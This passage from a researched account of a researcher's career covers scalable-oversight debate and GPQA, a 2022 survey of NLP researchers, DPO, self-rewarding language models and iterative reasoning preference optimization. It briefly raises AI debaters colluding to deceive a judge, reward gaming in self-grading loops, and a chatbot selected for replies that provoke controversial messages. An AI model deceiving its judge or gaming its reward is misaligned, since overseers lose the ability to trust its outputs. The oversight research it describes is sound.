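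A more basic objection is that hiding a story is an artificial way to make a judge ignorant. Debaters can settle many disputes about a story with a verified quotation, which they couldn't do in an argument about a new physics result. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) notes that Khan and colleagues also tried debate without a hidden text, using the same model as debater and judge, and found no gain over answering the question directly. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) repeats the objection to hidden texts and quotations, and instead measures how much each judge knows about the topic before the debate. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) also raises the risk that debate may fail if the debaters cooperate to deceive the judge.

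### GPQA: questions that need real expertise

GPQA ("Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A") avoids the artificial gap. Non-experts find its questions hard because they lack the training, even though they can look up anything they like. David Rein led the project, and five of its eight authors, including Rein and Bowman, had also worked on the human debates. Pang was the fifth author.

Experts in biology, physics and chemistry wrote the 448 multiple-choice questions. Other experts then tried to answer them, as did three skilled people from outside the field for each question. Steel.dev's *General reasoning benchmark* reports that experts with PhDs in the relevant field got 65 percent right, or 74 percent after discounting mistakes identified later, and that the non-experts got 34 percent, despite having at least half an hour and unrestricted use of the web. Guessing would be expected to get 25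 percent.

For scalable oversight, the gap between those figures is more useful than the difficulty of the questions, because it allows the test Pang describes in the dissertation: whether a model's help brings non-experts close to the experts. The weak point is the answer key. Even with the discount, experts disagreed with it about a quarter of the time, and some of those questions may be flawed.

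Most published scores therefore use GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that the expert checkers answered correctly but at most one of the three non-experts did. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPQA* page lists an expert baseline of 69.7 percent on this subset. On Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 has 30.6 percent, GPT-4o from May 2024 has 50.3, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led in September 2026 with 95.5.

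The top score amounts to about nine wrong answers, and the runner-up, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, was a quarter of a point behind. Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models because it no longer distinguishes between them, and Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* page now lists it as a legacy evaluation. Developers don't appear to have inflated their results, at least up to 2025. The research group Epoch AI ran the test itself on models from 2023 to 2025, and its scores mostly matched the ones developers reported.

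This success makes GPQA less useful for its original purpose. A non-expert who copied a leading model's answers would now beat the experts without supervising anything. Researchers can still use the questions if they assign a model to defend a wrong answer, as in the debates, or use a weaker model as the judge. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* took the second approach and included a version of GPQA among its tasks.

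### What NLP researchers believed in 2022

Pang was also ninth of eleven authors on a survey of the field's opinions, *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) ran the survey in May and June 2022, a few months before the release of ChatGPT. They wanted answers from active researchers, defined as people with at least two papers in the previous three years at venues of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the field's main society. Of the 480 people who completed the survey, 327 met that definition, about 5 percent of all the researchers who met it. The published results cover only those 327.

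Respondents agreed or disagreed with statements on a four-point scale, then guessed how many others would agree. Four of the statements concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI) and large-scale risks:

| Statement, in short | Agreed |
|---|---|
| NLP researchers should make understanding AGI a significant priority | 58% |
| Recent large-scale models are significant steps towards AGI | 57% |
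| Automation by AI could plausibly change society this century as much as the Industrial Revolution did | 73% |
| Decisions by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war | 36% |

These are the respondents' views. The paper doesn't report what Pang or the other authors think.

The researchers deliberately left AGI undefined in the survey, so people who agreed may have had different things in mind. Respondents criticized the nuclear war statement most sharply. Some said they would have agreed with a milder version, so the 36 percent agreement rate probably understates how many were seriously worried. Others objected to describing AI systems as making decisions at all, since people choose the training data and decide where to use the systems. Agreement was higher among women (46 percent) and among people who considered themselves part of an underrepresented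 minority (53 percent).

The sample overrepresented the United States, which supplied 58 percent of respondents but only 35 percent of the society's members, and underrepresented China, which supplied 3 percent of respondents and 9 percent of members. More than a third of respondents had heard about the survey on Twitter. Their guesses about other people's opinions are still informative, because the same respondents supplied both the guesses and the answers. They were most wrong about scale, expecting 47 percent to agree that existing techniques, with enough computing power and data, could solve practically any important problem in NLP, when only 17 percent did.

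## Meta: self-rewarding models, reasoning and later post-training work (2022–2026)

Jason Weston mentored Pang during the visiting post at FAIR, which began in October 2022. The main papers from this period are about finding rewards that cost less than paying people to rate every output.

Users' ordinary behaviour is one cheap source of feedback. Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, used public conversations with BlenderBot, a Meta chatbot, containing 3.1 million chatbot messages and as many from users. They tested several signals that a chatbot message was good: the user replied at all, the reply had at least 5 or 20 words, or it had at least 5 words and a positive or joyful tone. They trained a classifier to predict each signal, had the chatbot write 20 candidate messages, and used the one with the highest score. Human judges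 preferred selecting for replies of at least 20 words over the ordinary chatbot by 12 percentage points, and selecting for joy by 9.5. Selecting for any reply at all did not help, and it raised the share of controversial messages from 17 to 24.5 percent, possibly because provoking people gets them to answer. Selecting for joy halved that share to 8.5 percent. The 20-word version, which judges liked best, produced more unfriendly messages than the ordinary chatbot (12.5 percent against 9).

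### Preference pairs and DPO

Pang's next two papers at FAIR train models on preference pairs, which are two answers to the same prompt with one marked as better. The established approach was to train a separate reward function on these pairs and then apply RL. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, which skips the separate reward function and trains the language model on the pairs directly.

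The derivation starts from the usual RL objective, which is the reward minus β times the penalty for drifting from the original model. The model that maximizes it has a known form:

p(y | x) = p_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x).

Here p_ref is the original model, r is the reward, and Z(x) makes the probabilities of all possible answers to prompt x add up to 1. Z(x) is too expensive to compute, because there are too many possible answers. But the equation can be solved for the reward:

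r(x, y) = β log [p(y | x) / p_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x).

Rafailov and colleagues then assume that the probability of people preferring answer y_w to answer y_l is σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). This is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to describe comparisons. Both rewards contain the same β log Z(x), so the subtraction removes it. The loss for one pair is then

L_DPO = −log σ(β log [p(y_w | x) / p_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [p(y_l | x) / p_ref(y_l | x)]).

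Training on this loss raises the probability of the winning answer relative to the losing one. Pairs the model currently ranks in the wrong order have the most influence.

Suppose β is 0.1. At the start the model is identical to p_ref, so the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. If training doubles the winner's probability and halves the loser's, the loss falls to 0.63. It falls to the same value if training halves the winner's probability and cuts the loser's to an eighth, because the loss depends only on how much one changes relative to the other. DPO can therefore reduce its loss while making good answers less likely. Pang ran into this problem when applying DPO to reasoning.

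### A model that scores its own answers

Human preference pairs are expensive to collect, and a reward function trained on them normally stays fixed while the language model improves. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan, Pang and colleagues had one model both write answers and grade them, so that its grading could improve too. Weizhe Yuan led the work, and Pang was the second of seven authors.

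They started with Llama 2 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters. They first trained it on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of grading. A model had written the grading examples, but the researchers kept only those whose scores ranked the answers in the same order as people had. The result was iteration 1. One full round of self-rewarding then went as follows:

1. A separate, fixed model, Llama 2-Chat, wrote new prompts after seeing eight examples.
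2. The model in training wrote four candidate answers to each prompt.
3. The same model graded each answer out of five, adding points for qualities such as relevance, clarity and expertise. It did this three times, and the researchers averaged the scores.
4. The answers with the highest and lowest scores became a preference pair. If the scores were equal, the researchers discarded the pair.
5. DPO training on these pairs produced the next model, which then went through the same steps.

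The model from iteration 1 produced 3,964 pairs, and the model from iteration 2 produced 6,942.

| Measure | Iteration 1 | Iteration 2 | Iteration 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against GPT-4 Turbo, judged by GPT-4 | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| MT-Bench conversations, graded by GPT-4 out of 10 | 6.78 | 7.01 | 7.25 |
| Agreement with people on which of two answers is better | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics problems) | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |

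The third model won more often against GPT-4 Turbo than Claude 2 (17.2 percent) or an earlier GPT-4 (15.8 percent) did. The evidence that grading improved is weaker. A model trained only on the human-written answers agreed with people 65.1 percent of the time. The initial grading examples raised that by 13.6 points, and the two rounds of self-rewarding added only 3 more. Performance on mathematics got slightly worse.

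By iteration 3, answers were on average 2.3 times as long as in iteration 1, and Yuan and colleagues note that longer answers tend to get higher quality ratings. They also compared answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model had written which, and the results agreed with GPT-4's. This check was small, and the human judges may also have favoured longer answers.

Yuan and colleagues call their results preliminary. They ran only three iterations in one setting, did no safety evaluation, and left open whether the method leads to reward gaming. This is a concern because self-rewarding updates the judge without the new human judgments that Pang had favoured in the earlier study of reward gaming, so a mistake that the model makes both as writer and as judge could survive every round. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a simplified version in which the reward is the log-probability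 that the model gives its own answer. Training then reinforces answers that were already likely, which helps only if those answers tend to be good.

### Learning from right and wrong solutions

Self-rewarding did little to improve mathematical performance, but a program can check mathematical answers. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (Pang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) therefore replaced the model's grades with a comparison to the known answer. Pang was first author, and his five co-authors included both of his doctoral advisors and Weston.

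Their main test used GSM8K, which has about 7,500 training problems. In one, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the model must find the total. The model writes out its reasoning steps, called a chain of thought, before giving a final answer. The correct answer is 72, so a solution that stops at 24, the number sold in May, is wrong.

In each round, the current model wrote 30 solutions to every problem. The researchers sorted them into correct and incorrect, and added the dataset's human-written solution to the correct group so that it was never empty. They formed 10 pairs per problem, each with one correct and one incorrect solution, and left out problems the model had solved every time. This gave 55,000 to 60,000 pairs per round. They trained the model on these pairs and used the updated model to write the next round's solutions.

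The loss adds a likelihood term to DPO:

L = L_DPO − α × log p(y_w | x) / |y_w|.

Here y_w is the correct solution, including its chain of thought, and |y_w| is its length. The reference model in L_DPO is the model from the previous round. Pang and colleagues set α to 1. The extra term trains the model by ordinary maximum likelihood, mostly on examples the model generated itself.

| Training of Llama-2-70B-Chat | GSM8K accuracy |
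|---|---|
| No further training | 55.6% |
| Maximum likelihood on human solutions | 63.5% |
| Maximum likelihood on correct solutions from the pairs | 65.2% |
| DPO alone, one round | 61.8% |
| DPO with the likelihood term, round 1 | 73.1% |
| Round 2 | 78.0% |
| Round 3 | 81.1% |
| Round 4 | 81.6% |

Adding the likelihood term raised the score by over 11 points in the first round, using the same pairs. To find out why, Pang and colleagues tracked the probabilities of the solutions during training. With DPO alone, the correct solutions became less likely, but the probability of the incorrect ones fell faster, as when the first halves and the second drops to an eighth. With maximum likelihood alone, both the correct and incorrect solutions became more likely. Only the combination made the correct solutions more likely and the incorrect ones less likely.

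*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, a 2026 guide that still teaches the method, suggests instead that a winning answer may be so unlike the model's own writing that DPO alone does not teach the model to produce similar ones. This explanation fits this experiment poorly, because the model had written nearly all the winning solutions. *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks* (2025) gives the simpler and better explanation that losses of this kind do not guarantee that the better answer's probability goes up.

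The benefit varied by task. On MATH, a set of competition problems, accuracy rose from 12.5 to 20.8 percent over three rounds, while one round of DPO alone left it at 12.4. On ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, accuracy rose from 77.8 to 86.7 percent. One round of DPO alone raised it to 82.8 percent, only 2 points less than one round with the likelihood term.

The gains also shrank quickly. On GSM8K, the four rounds added 17.5, 4.9, 3.1 and 0.5 points. Every round reused the same problems, and a better model makes fewer mistakes to learn from, so the number of pairs on ARC-Challenge dropped from about 20,000 to 11,000 and then 5,000. For the last two GSM8K rounds, the researchers sampled more randomly from the model, hoping to get enough wrong solutions. Repeating the process still helped more than adding pairs to a single round, since two rounds reached 78.0 percent on GSM8K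 and one round with twice as many pairs reached 74.8 percent.

The method needs problems with known answers and checks only the final answer, so a solution that reaches the right answer through bad reasoning and luck counts as correct. This should happen often on ARC-Challenge, where a guess among four options is right a quarter of the time, but accuracy still improved. Pang and colleagues did not test the method on open-ended requests.

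### Adoption, and the move to reinforcement learning

Meta used the likelihood term in Llama 3, released the same year. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), which cites Pang and colleagues, the developers added the term to DPO with a weight of 0.2 to preserve the format of the answers and stop the probability of winning answers from falling. They were training the model to follow human preferences in general, so the term proved useful beyond problems with checkable answers. Pang also lists EvolutionaryScale's *ESM3*, a language model for proteins, as a notable use of the method. *Atla Selene Mini* (2025) describes a model with 8 billion parameters that evaluates other models' answers. Its developers trained it with the same combined loss in 16 hours on eight GPUs.

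The Llama 3 developers had also tried PPO, a common RL algorithm, and found that DPO needed less computing power and performed better. Reasoning training has since moved the other way. *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training* (2026) describes RL as a central technique for post-training. In the usual setup, which *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) sets out, the model answers a problem, a program or another model compares the result with the known answer, and training maximizes the average reward,

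E[R(x, y_pred, y)],

where y_pred is the model's answer and y is the known one. The reward can be the same right-or-wrong check that Pang and colleagues used. The difference is that the model learns from new attempts throughout training, instead of from a large batch of pairs that it wrote before the round began.

Pang and He had avoided this approach with GOLD, partly because they lacked a reliable reward function. A check against a known answer is much harder to fool than a classifier, at least for the final answer. Researchers have since also tried rewards that don't require known answers, for example by rewarding an answer that matches the majority of the model's attempts.

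### Better judges and better problems

After the two FAIR papers, Pang contributed to several projects that other people led. Two of these were about judging answers, which is still necessary when a program can't check them.

*Self-Taught Evaluators* (2024), led by Tianlu Wang, with Pang seventh of ten authors, uses no human preference labels to train a model to judge answers. The researchers started from unlabelled instructions, generated artificial preference pairs, and trained the judge on them. They repeated the process using the improved judge. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey, reports that this raised the accuracy of Llama 3 70B on RewardBench, a benchmark for judges, from 75.4 to 88.3 percent. That matched the best reward models trained on human labels. The survey also warns that repeated training of this kind can amplify a model's initial biases, much the same concern as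 with self-rewarding.

An ordinary reward model gives an answer a single number without explaining it. Critic-RM, introduced by Yu, Chen and colleagues (2024) in *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models*, keeps the human labels and adds written critiques. The researchers had a model write several critiques of each answer, each with a score, and kept those whose scores agreed with the human preference. They then trained the model to write critiques first, and gradually shifted the training towards predicting the reward from the answer and its critique. This improved accuracy on preference benchmarks by 3.7 to 7.3 percent compared with standard reward models and language models used as judges. The critiques also helped models correct faulty reasoning, with gains of 2.5 to 3.2 percent. Pang was sixth of thirteen authors.

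A critique can reach the right verdict for bad reasons and still pass a filter based on scores. *EnGRICH* (2026) tests for this directly. It uses GPT-5.5 to turn people's written feedback into a checklist of three to seven points, then measures how many of those points a model's critique recovers.

Prompt Curriculum Learning is about how to choose training problems. A model learns little from a problem it always or never solves, because every attempt gets the same reward. If the model succeeds with probability p, the variance of a right-or-wrong reward is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and 0.09 when p is 0.9. Pang had already dealt with a version of this issue in the reasoning work, where problems without any wrong solutions dropped out.

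Developers can find suitable training problems by having the model attempt each one several times, but this is slow. In *Prompt Curriculum Learning for Efficient LLM Post-Training*, Gao, Kim and colleagues (2025) instead train a second model alongside the first to predict how hard each problem currently is for the first, and select those of intermediate difficulty. Selection was 12.1 times faster than with trial solutions on MATH and 16.9 times faster on DeepScaleR, another mathematics dataset, though training as a whole speeds up by less. The method either achieved the best performance in the comparison or reached a similar level in much less time. Pang was sixth of seven authors. Within months, *Actor-Curator* (2026) reported that another learned method of choosing problems outperformed Prompt Curriculum Learning in tests of up to 100 training steps on a model with 3 billion parameters.

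### Last confirmed position

In September 2024, Pang described the Llama job as post-training work. The latest confirmation of Pang's affiliation with Meta is the Critic-RM paper, dated 25 November 2024, which came from Meta's GenAI group and collaborators at the Georgia Institute of Technology. Pang also co-wrote Prompt Curriculum Learning, which appeared in October 2025, with Liang Tan, another Critic-RM author, and others. This suggests a continuing connection with Meta colleagues, but it does not establish where Pang worked then or in December 2026.
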